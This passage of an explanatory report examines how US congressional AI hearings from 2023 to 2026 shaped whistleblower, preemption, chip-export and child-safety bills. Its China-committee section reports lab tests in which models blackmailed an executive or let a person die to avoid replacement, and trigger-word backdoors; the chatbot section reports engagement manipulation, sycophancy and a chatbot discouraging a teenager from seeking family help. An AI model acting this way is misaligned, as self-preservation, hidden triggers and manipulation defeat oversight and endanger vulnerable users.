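Both definitions closely match Saunders's testimony. The second is stronger evidence of a connection, because a general whistleblower bill would be unlikely to single out the theft of AI models. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn had all attended the hearing.

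The open letter had already pointed out the gap in the law in June 2024, three months before the hearing. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements, and Grassley publicly criticised the company. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites such agreements as the reason for the bill. The theft of AI models was also a common worry in Washington by the time of the hearing. The hearing probably helped recruit sponsors, but Grassley was already interested in the problem.

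The bill would protect warnings to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone with authority inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, so the bill would not have solved his problem. It would protect an engineer who reported flaws like those Saunders described, but it would not require the company to fix them.

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, showed no further activity by July 2026. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August the proposal had not become law, and Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act.

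### State laws and the other requests

Harris had the clearest link to a state law of any witness, but it predated the hearing. He had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes, which were awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature when he testified. Newsom signed them the same day, and a federal judge struck both down in 2025.

California's SB 53 protects some AI whistleblowers, but only when the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Senate hearing probably did not prompt these protections, because California's legislature had already passed a bill with whistleblower protections in August 2024, which Newsom vetoed.

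Toner and Saunders also wanted independent checks on AI developers, and Toner suggested a federal authority to license auditors. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a House bill for audits and transparency reports, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That September California set up systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors. Harris and Toner had asked for more money for the government's AI Safety Institute, and in June 2026 a House committee advanced a measure to write its successor into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Many other people had asked for these policies by 2026, so their resemblance to the testimony is weak evidence of the hearing's influence.

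Other requests made less progress. Harris endorsed the licensing in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, but struggled when Senator John Kennedy asked what a licensed company would have to do. Harris answered that systems should not harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. These requirements are too general for a regulator to enforce. Blumenthal said the framework's legislative text would be ready "very, very shortly", but the bill that he and Hawley introduced a year later centred on government testing.

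Three of the witnesses described incentives under which employees advance by launching products, and no bill seems to have addressed them. Mitchell also wanted an agency that workers could call with a hypothetical question before deciding whether to report their employer. Grassley's bill lists officials who may receive a report but creates no office to give that advice.

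## US Congress, 2025: competition with China and the attempt to block state laws

In September 2024 Toner told senators that competition with China was an "all-purpose excuse" for doing little about AI. On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz, held a hearing on that competition, "Winning the AI Race". It was the biggest congressional hearing on AI since Donald Trump's return to the White House. Four company executives testified: Sam Altman of OpenAI; Lisa Su of AMD, which designs AI chips; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported that the mood in Congress had swung in two years towards "scant, if any, regulation".

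Most of the questions in the transcript published by Tech Policy Press concerned power plants, permits, chip exports and jobs, a large change from 2023. Several senators also raised deepfakes, biased algorithms and children's use of chatbots. Senator Tim Sheehy joked that he worried less about the Terminator with the four witnesses in charge, and asked each for five words on what the government should do to win. They asked for electricians, a better supply chain and freedom to build large things.

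Senator John Fetterman came closest to raising loss of control when he asked about "the singularity". Altman said AI tools would start helping to create their successors, and that people should approach this with "humility and some caution". Fetterman thanked him and did not pursue the subject.

### How narrow was the American lead?

Cruz asked each witness who was winning the AI race and how close China was, and none of them gave a figure. Altman thought American models were the best in the world, but by "not a huge amount of time". Su said America led in chips but China was catching up, because developers can get a lot done without the best chips. Smith called it a close race.

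The estimates of the US lead over China came from senators. Eric Schmitt guessed that Chinese language models were two to six months behind and Chinese chips a couple of years behind, but admitted that it was hard to know. Cynthia Lummis said the lead was shrinking to about six months. Neither cited a source, and no witness corrected them or offered a better estimate.

The main evidence was a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025 and that competed with leading American models at lower cost. Altman called it "not a huge deal". Su and Smith thought it mattered more than that but was not a shock, and Intrator thought its main effect had been to alert the public to China's abilities. Altman, the least alarmed witness, had a reason to play the model down because DeepSeek's app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads, but he was also the best placed to judge it.

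Smith also defined the race differently from most of the senators. He thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78% of people live in neither China nor the United States. If he is right, a few months' lead in research matters less than whether foreign customers can buy American products and trust them, and some safety rules might help build that trust.

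### Altman and Smith on approval before release

In 2023 Altman had asked senators for an agency to license the most capable models. In 2025 Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

Cruz's question wrongly implied that developers need permission to release AI models in the EU. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, but it does not require them to get permission before release. Cruz also said that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the state legislature passed it and Governor Newsom vetoed it. No witness corrected either point.

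Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, but added that policy could easily go too far and that he had become more afraid of this "as I've learned more about how the world works". He accepted rules based on risk and praised outside testing, but he was the only one of the four witnesses who said the country did not need the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set AI standards.

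No senator quoted Altman's 2023 proposal to him, so the committee never learned why he had changed his position. Fortune (2025) noted that the two hearings had different subjects, which explains some of the change in emphasis but not the reversal. OpenAI also had more to lose from a licensing requirement by 2025, when more than 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, and the new administration was hostile to regulation. Altman may also have been persuaded by the arguments against licensing.

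Smith's reversal got less attention. In September 2023 he had asked the Senate for an independent agency and licences for advanced models. In 2025 he agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels".

### The ten-year ban on state laws

In his last question, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach sounded great. The others broadly agreed. The next week, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill.

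The hearing probably did not produce the ban. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote for the institute that he had urged another House committee on 8 April to preempt state AI proposals or put a moratorium on them. He too used the phrase "learning period" in May. Smith traced the idea to an article that Cruz and the former senator Phil Gramm had published in 2024. At the hearing, Cruz collected four endorsements of an existing plan in about a minute.

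On 21 May, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee discussed the ban on state AI laws, which the full committee had approved a week earlier. The official record is the committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2025). According to the committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America’s AI Opportunity*, the subcommittee's chair, Gus Bilirakis, argued that heavy rules could stop the next great American company from getting started, and that the country risked losing its lead to China, which was "close on our heels".

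Supporters of blocking state laws relied on Adam Thierer's count of AI-related bills. In *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), he wrote that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 in under five months. He also warned that developers would be squeezed between European rules and those of states such as California.

The number of state AI bills does not measure how hard it is for a company to comply with state laws, because most bills never pass and many laws would not affect a given company. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100, with nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. A law on election deepfakes, for example, would have little effect on a startup that makes accounting software. The worry about compliance is still reasonable, because a company with ten employees cannot follow the law in 50 states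 as easily as Microsoft can.

Democrats answered that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Schakowsky (2025), in *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, called the ban "a big handout to Big Tech" that would remove privacy and anti-scam protections. Trahan (2025), in *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan*, listed federal bills on privacy, whistleblowers and independent audits that she said Republicans had blocked. The Democrats' witness, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, also defended the states' role.

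The statements from both sides concerned innovation and consumer protection and left out the catastrophic risks that had dominated the 2023 hearings. Yet the ten-year ban would also have affected laws on those risks, and it would probably have made California's SB 53 unenforceable. That law, passed four months later, was the first to adopt the warning about AI and biological weapons.

### Who defeated the ban?

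Senate rules require a budget bill's provisions to concern money, so senators tied the ban to federal funds. The text Cruz's committee released on 5 June involved $500 million in new broadband money. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) gives the example of Tennessee, which might have had to choose between federal funding and enforcing its laws on deepfakes and on AI in education.

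Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had asked about privacy and musicians' rights at the July 2023 hearing on AI. In 2025 she objected that the ban would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety, then agreed to a compromise with Cruz. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* describes the compromise as a pause of five years instead of ten, with exemptions for certain laws.

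The compromise lasted about a day. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it did nothing for children or consumers and called it "Section 230 on steroids", according to IAPP. Blackburn abandoned it and joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the ban altogether. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against it, and Cruz voted for it.

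Sources differ on which senators they credit for the amendment that struck the moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side, names Cantwell and Blackburn. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, thanks all four sponsors in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, said Blackburn had led the effort, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

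Sanders also deserves some credit, because she had organised a letter against the ban from 17 Republican governors. State legislators from all 50 states and 40 attorneys general opposed it too. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the ban, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta. State officials from the president's own party were probably decisive, since Democratic opposition alone could not have stopped a budget bill. The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition, because once the compromise had failed and the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had no reason to vote for it.

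### Laboratory tests at the China committee

Six days before the vote, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Despite its title, it became one of the most serious discussions of loss of control that Congress had held. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary posted on the online forum LessWrong, quotes a description of the hearing as "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

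The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark argued that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". He told members that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027.

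Clark described a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers asked it to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in such tests, but that the situation was extreme and nobody had yet seen this behaviour in the real world.

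Two of the 14 members who asked questions raised such results themselves, according to the transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, asked about a newer experiment in which a model could let a person die to avoid being replaced. Clark confirmed that this sometimes happened in extreme test conditions.

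Neal Dunn, a Republican, had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said yes. Anthropic had shown that a developer can train a model to act differently when its input contains a trigger word. One of his teams would need about a month to check a model for this. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

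Two other members asked about loss of control without citing the tests. Jill Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of its own systems, and requested written answers because her time had run out. Nathaniel Moran asked about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research behind more capable ones. Clark said nobody would want a model that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its successor. Beall called a system that could build its own successors "the very clear red line", and Moran agreed. In July 2023, only one senator had asked about loss of control.

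Members responded to these answers in more conventional ways. Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chair, John Moolenaar, announced a bill that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Moolenaar promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Krishnamoorthi also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, under which artificial general intelligence would have to be "aligned with human values". This bill was the closest to the laboratory results, but it would be the hardest to enforce. Russell had told the Senate in 2023 that researchers had no way to find out what objectives a language model had formed.

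Clark encouraged the focus on China. "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," he said of the blackmail result, which came from his own company's model. He reported that DeepSeek's systems had the same risks as American ones but lacked the safeguards. Krishnamoorthi had tested this with one request, for a blog post promoting anorexia. Claude refused and DeepSeek wrote it. This shows a difference in safeguards against harmful requests, but not that American companies can control a model that resists replacement.

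Clark also gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suggested that safety and speed conflict. Clark compared safety research to seat belts, which helped sell cars, and said "we do not see there being a tradeoff here". Later Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be required for some high-risk uses. Clark said the question showed the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He thought it was too early to decide and wanted agreed tests first, ideally within a year.

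That was a retreat for Anthropic. The three leading developers that testified in both years all asked for less in 2025:

| Company | Position in 2023 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | An agency should license the most capable models | Approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| Microsoft (Smith) | Licences for advanced models and high-risk uses | Avoid pre-approval, including by states |
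| Anthropic (Amodei, then Clark) | Compulsory safety tests before release | Too early to say whether tests should be compulsory |

Clark was more willing to differ from the other companies on the proposed ban on state AI laws, which was days from a vote. He preferred a federal framework, but told Seth Moulton that without one the country should "retain optionality" for the states. Beall also wanted national rules, and he wanted them to preempt state laws.

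### Preemption after the vote

Late in 2025, Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so this one depended on judges and on the same kind of financial pressure that the Senate had just rejected.

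In January 2026 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the administration's AI plan before a House committee. Tech Policy Press reported that Democrats attacked the administration's campaign against state rules. California still went ahead with measures on evaluators and auditors that September.

### Nvidia's chief executive revises a claim

If a narrow lead over China was a reason for light rules, it was also a reason for Congress to look closely at how China was getting American technology. At the June 2025 hearing, Beall cited a think-tank estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. When he mentioned the figure a second time, he said "over 100,000" and dropped the word "estimated".

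Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, had long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced ones to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 and told the chair, Republican Tim Scott, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling.

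Huang also described Nvidia's concerns about Megaspeed, a major customer in Singapore. He said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, the same month that Beall gave Congress the estimate. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

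Huang said Nvidia had followed the export rules but could not control how chips moved through a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He also said America must win the AI race. In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, had told senators that no company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, but Scott's committee was now treating Nvidia as a chokepoint.

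The committee's questions alone probably do not explain Huang's reversal. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that House lawmakers had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier. He had also been removed and reinstated as chief executive after reports about his private life, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The hearing added a public statement under oath that senators can compare with Nvidia's earlier denials. Scott said he would demand that the company preserve its records, a demand no senator made after the OpenAI insiders testified in 2024.

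### Would safety rules hand China the lead?

The argument holds only if the US lead is small, safety rules would use up much of it, and China would not also slow down.

Witnesses gave some support for the first, but no measurements. As evidence for the second, Cruz said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50% larger, because of technology and shale gas. Shale has nothing to do with internet rules, and the comparison ignores population growth and exchange rates. Altman gave more direct evidence, saying that OpenAI often launched products months later in the EU because of a long process before release. But a later product launch in Europe does not delay the research behind the next model.

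No witness estimated how long a safety test takes, although the argument depends most on that number. The month Clark gave for finding a hidden trigger is a rough guide. If such a check stopped all other work, it would use up a sixth of a six-month lead. In practice, a company can keep training its next model while one team tests the last, so the loss should be smaller. A licence that took a year to obtain could cause a longer delay, and so could 50 sets of conflicting rules. The members who warned about regulation rarely said whether they meant tests, licences or conflicting rules.

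On the third point, Mahnken told Johnson that too much attention to safety would "absolutely" slow America down, and that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about risks in China. Nobody at the hearing tested that suspicion. Toner had told senators nine months earlier that China regulated its own AI companies heavily, and China had signed the Bletchley declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023. Neither fact shows that China would match strict American rules, but together they make it hard to assume that China has no interest in safety. Senator Ruben Gallego challenged the China argument at a hearing in September 2026.

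Beall made the most useful point, that what matters is the difference between the two countries' speeds, so America can widen the gap by slowing China as well as by moving faster itself. On the evidence Congress heard, access to chips mattered more than safety testing, since Su, Clark and Beall all described computing power as the basis of the competition. Yet in December 2025, three days before he signed the order against state AI laws, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

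## US Senate, September 2025: parents testify about chatbots

On 16 September 2025 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the harm that chatbots do to children. The chair, Josh Hawley, had invited AI companies and personally asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone, but no company took part. Three parents testified under oath, as did Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association (APA). *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) is the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing. Within six weeks senators had introduced two bills that covered much of what the witnesses wanted.

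### The three families

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Garcia testified that its chatbots drew him into sexual role play and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a person.

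Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework. In his written statement for *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) quoted messages in which ChatGPT compared itself favourably with Adam's brother and discouraged Adam from letting his family see that he was in danger.

The third parent, a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Within months he withdrew from his family, stopped eating and began to harm himself. She had set screen-time limits and parental controls. By the time of the hearing he was living in a residential treatment centre.

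All three families had sued, so their accounts were also claims in litigation.

### What the evidence can show about cause

The chat logs were the parents' strongest evidence because they record what the chatbots wrote and do not depend on anyone's memory. Doe could also compare dates, and she said her son's first injuries coincided with messages in which a chatbot had brought up self-harm.

Nobody can tell from a chat log what would have happened without the chatbot. Raine told Hawley that Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently at one point. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be partly right, since a chatbot can make an existing danger worse. Raine also reported that ChatGPT had mentioned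 suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That number is hard to interpret, because chatbots usually write more than their users and the count may include referrals to a crisis line.

In his written statement, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Torney (2025) described tests in which Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory posed as teenagers in conversations with leading chatbots. Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations about suicide or self-harm. The teen version of Google's Gemini encouraged a tester who described symptoms of psychosis. The Washington Post reviewed the Meta tests and reproduced many of the results.

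These tests are good evidence that the safeguards could fail and that Meta had not fixed them, since testers were still getting harmful answers the night before the hearing. They don't show how often real teenagers get such answers, or what happens to those who do. Torney's statement doesn't give the number of conversations behind the one-in-five figure. In his later answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025), Torney said that platforms' terms of service create "significant legal uncertainty" for independent testing.

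The population data were weakest on whether chatbots cause harm. Common Sense Media's national survey measured use rather than harm. It found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, a category that in Torney's definition includes ChatGPT when someone uses it for emotional support. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, the APA's written statement (Prinstein, 2025), cited research linking the use of AI for companionship with greater loneliness and worse mental health. That research collected data at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. The cited manuscript was also unpublished and, judging by its title, about young adults. Prinstein acknowledged that he relied on preprints and preliminary data, and that he had seen no epidemiological data on how many people use chatbots for therapy.

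His written statement said "emerging research suggests" that children trust AI more than their parents and teachers. At the hearing, he dropped that caution and said "Science reveals" it. Judging by their titles, the two works he cited for the claim are a study of social media and mental health and a set of recommendations for parents and early childhood educators.

Raine also cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. Altman had worked it out in an interview from rough figures of about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and about a tenth of the world's population using ChatGPT. The estimate would be the same if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so it isn't evidence that ChatGPT causes suicides. It does show how many people a better response might reach, which is a good reason to improve the responses.

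Senators made some claims stronger. Doe had said that Character.AI's terms capped its liability at $100. Hawley restated this as an offer of $100, Doe agreed with that description, and Senators Dick Durbin and Marsha Blackburn repeated it.

### What the companies said and did

A few hours before the hearing, OpenAI promised to detect users under 18 and to let parents set "blackout hours" when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Child advocacy groups criticised the announcement. After the hearing, Character.AI's maker sent its sympathies to the families, Little Apple Post (2025) reported. In written answers to the committee, Raine later cited a Washington Post columnist who had got around OpenAI's new parental controls in minutes.

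Two days after the hearing, Senator Hawley demanded documents on chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

Character.AI made the largest change. On 29 October it announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which is close to what Garcia had asked for. The hearing was one of several pressures on the company, which also faced lawsuits and regulators. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. Raine had asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam used, unless it could guarantee that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the reason it gave was that few people still chose it.

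### Three claims about how chatbots work

Torney and Prinstein argued that these cases followed from the way companies build chatbots. Prinstein told Senator Amy Klobuchar that the problem was the programming that keeps children engaged, not the content. The distinction matters in court because Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output, and a harmful design is easier to treat as a defective product than harmful text is.

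**Companies tune chatbots for engagement.** Torney said companion apps validate users' emotions and ask follow-up questions to prolong conversations. Hawley asked whether this was deliberate, and Torney said it was, but he had no internal company documents to prove intent. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School provided better evidence in a 2025 working paper. They examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbot replied manipulatively to roughly four in ten, for example by making users feel guilty or hinting that they would miss out. In experiments, these replies kept people talking longer.

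The evidence about ChatGPT is more mixed. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not measure success by time spent, though it did look at whether people came back. That November, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o that did well on users' return visits, although staff who tried it thought something was off. The same Harvard group had also found that companions can reduce loneliness, at least in the short term. Torney cited that paper for the companies' claim, but called the claim "false and dangerous" without saying what was wrong with the study.

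**Safeguards weaken in long conversations.** The best evidence is an admission by OpenAI. In August 2025, on the day Adam's parents sued, the company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. It had little reason to invent such a flaw while being sued. Torney attributed the problem to growing conversations pushing the safety instructions out of the model's working memory, but he cited no test of this. If he is right, a developer can repeat the instructions, but if the model's trained behaviour drifts, the developer has to train it differently and test it on long conversations. OpenAI said in October that its newest model had stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, by the company's own measurement.

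**Chatbots agree too readily.** Researchers call this sycophancy. One well-understood cause is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Prinstein cited a preprint by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford. In their next study, in October 2025, they found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they trusted the flattering model more. So a company that follows its users' preferences may make the problem worse. The participants were adults, and the experiments concerned everyday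 disputes, not suicidal thoughts.

### From the testimony to the GUARD Act

By 14 October, four weeks after the hearing, Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors (Axios, *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*, 2025). He introduced it as the GUARD Act on 28 October, with 19 cosponsors from both parties. Parents attended the press conference, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025).

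The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both the original text and the version that the Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026:

| What witnesses said or asked for | October 2025 text | May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep under-18s off AI companions (Garcia, Torney) | Ban, with age checks for users of nearly all chatbots | Ban, with age checks only for AI companions |
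| Remind users often that a chatbot is not human (Prinstein) | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start only |
| Stop chatbots from posing as therapists (Prinstein) | Included | Included |
| Chatbots encouraged self-harm (the parents) | A crime to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that encourages it, whatever the user's age | A crime only if the chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors |
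| Let families sue (Doe, Torney) | Not included | Not included |
| Test products before release (Doe, Garcia) | Not included | Not included |

The committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000, but its version protects fewer people. Raine had told senators that he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to Adam. The original text would have protected people that age from encouragement to self-harm, but the committee removed that protection.

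It is also unclear whether the ban would have kept Adam off ChatGPT. The committee's definition clearly covers chatbots that play a lasting character, as Character.AI's do. A general assistant counts only if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets another condition, such as responding to a user's emotional disclosures. ChatGPT's conversations with Adam seem to fit, but conversations about homework would not.

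Neither version of the bill limits designs that prolong conversations, requires tests of long conversations, or mentions flattery, so none of the three technical claims became a legal duty. The 30-minute reminder came closest, but the committee removed it. The bill addresses the harms the parents described by keeping children away from one kind of product, and mostly does not regulate how that product is designed for adults.

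The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the original October bill was an age-gating mandate that could reach almost every public chatbot. That criticism applies less to the May text, which narrowed the age checks. The main remaining objection is to the ban itself. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that companions can help some minors as tutors or coaches and that the bill takes the decision away from parents. Nobody at the hearing made that case, though a company witness probably would have.

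### The other bills

At the hearing, Durbin described the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies under federal law for harm their systems cause. He and Hawley introduced it on 29 September. It would treat AI systems as products and allow claims over defective design or missing warnings. The GUARD Act did not include a right to sue.

| Bill | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Unanimous committee vote on 30 April 2026; awaiting a full Senate vote in late June |
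| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025; no known committee vote |
| SAFE KIDS Act (Curtis and Schiff), on chatbot safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Kim and Husted's bill on companion chatbots | Introduced in July 2026 |

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January will lapse. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describe the two newest.

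In the House, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee questioned two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher about chatbots' risks and benefits on 18 November 2025, but no parents or companies. In June 2026 the House passed a broader package on children's online safety. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the package "toothless" and that a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots.

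States moved faster than Congress. California's law on companion chatbots, which Garcia had supported, passed the legislature days before the Senate hearing, and Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law requires reminders that the chatbot is not human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it creates a right to sue. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes companies, which were absent from the Senate hearing, trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products.

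State attorneys general also sued OpenAI, Florida's in June 2026 and eight more in October. They alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe for children when it was not. OpenAI pointed to its protections for younger users. The suits rely on existing law and could force companies to hand over the internal evidence about design that the Senate hearing lacked.

### Why these claims reached a bill in weeks

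Garcia sued in October 2024, a year before the GUARD Act, and Common Sense Media was already asking legislators to ban companion apps for minors in April 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) notes that the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven chatbot providers shortly before the hearing. Durbin named his bill before any witness spoke, so the bill cannot have come from the testimony.

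The evidence that the hearing influenced legislation is stronger for the GUARD Act. Six of the seven senators who attended sponsored the act, and its rules on therapists and repeated reminders match Prinstein's requests. But California's bill already included repeated reminders, and no earlier draft of the GUARD Act is public, so nobody outside Hawley's office can tell what the hearing changed.

Warnings about loss of control took much longer to lead to a bill. Bengio and Russell warned senators about it in July 2023, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for government testing, which covered it, came 26 months later, on the same day as the AI LEAD Act. One reason is that the parents could name the children who were harmed. Senators take little political risk when they respond to a bereaved father, and parents were watching when the committee voted on the GUARD Act. After that vote, Hawley's office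 said in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that children had died or harmed themselves "at the direction of" chatbots. Mark Warner, a Democratic cosponsor, had said only that chatbots were "contributing to" self-harm, in *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Warner's wording is closer to what the evidence supports.

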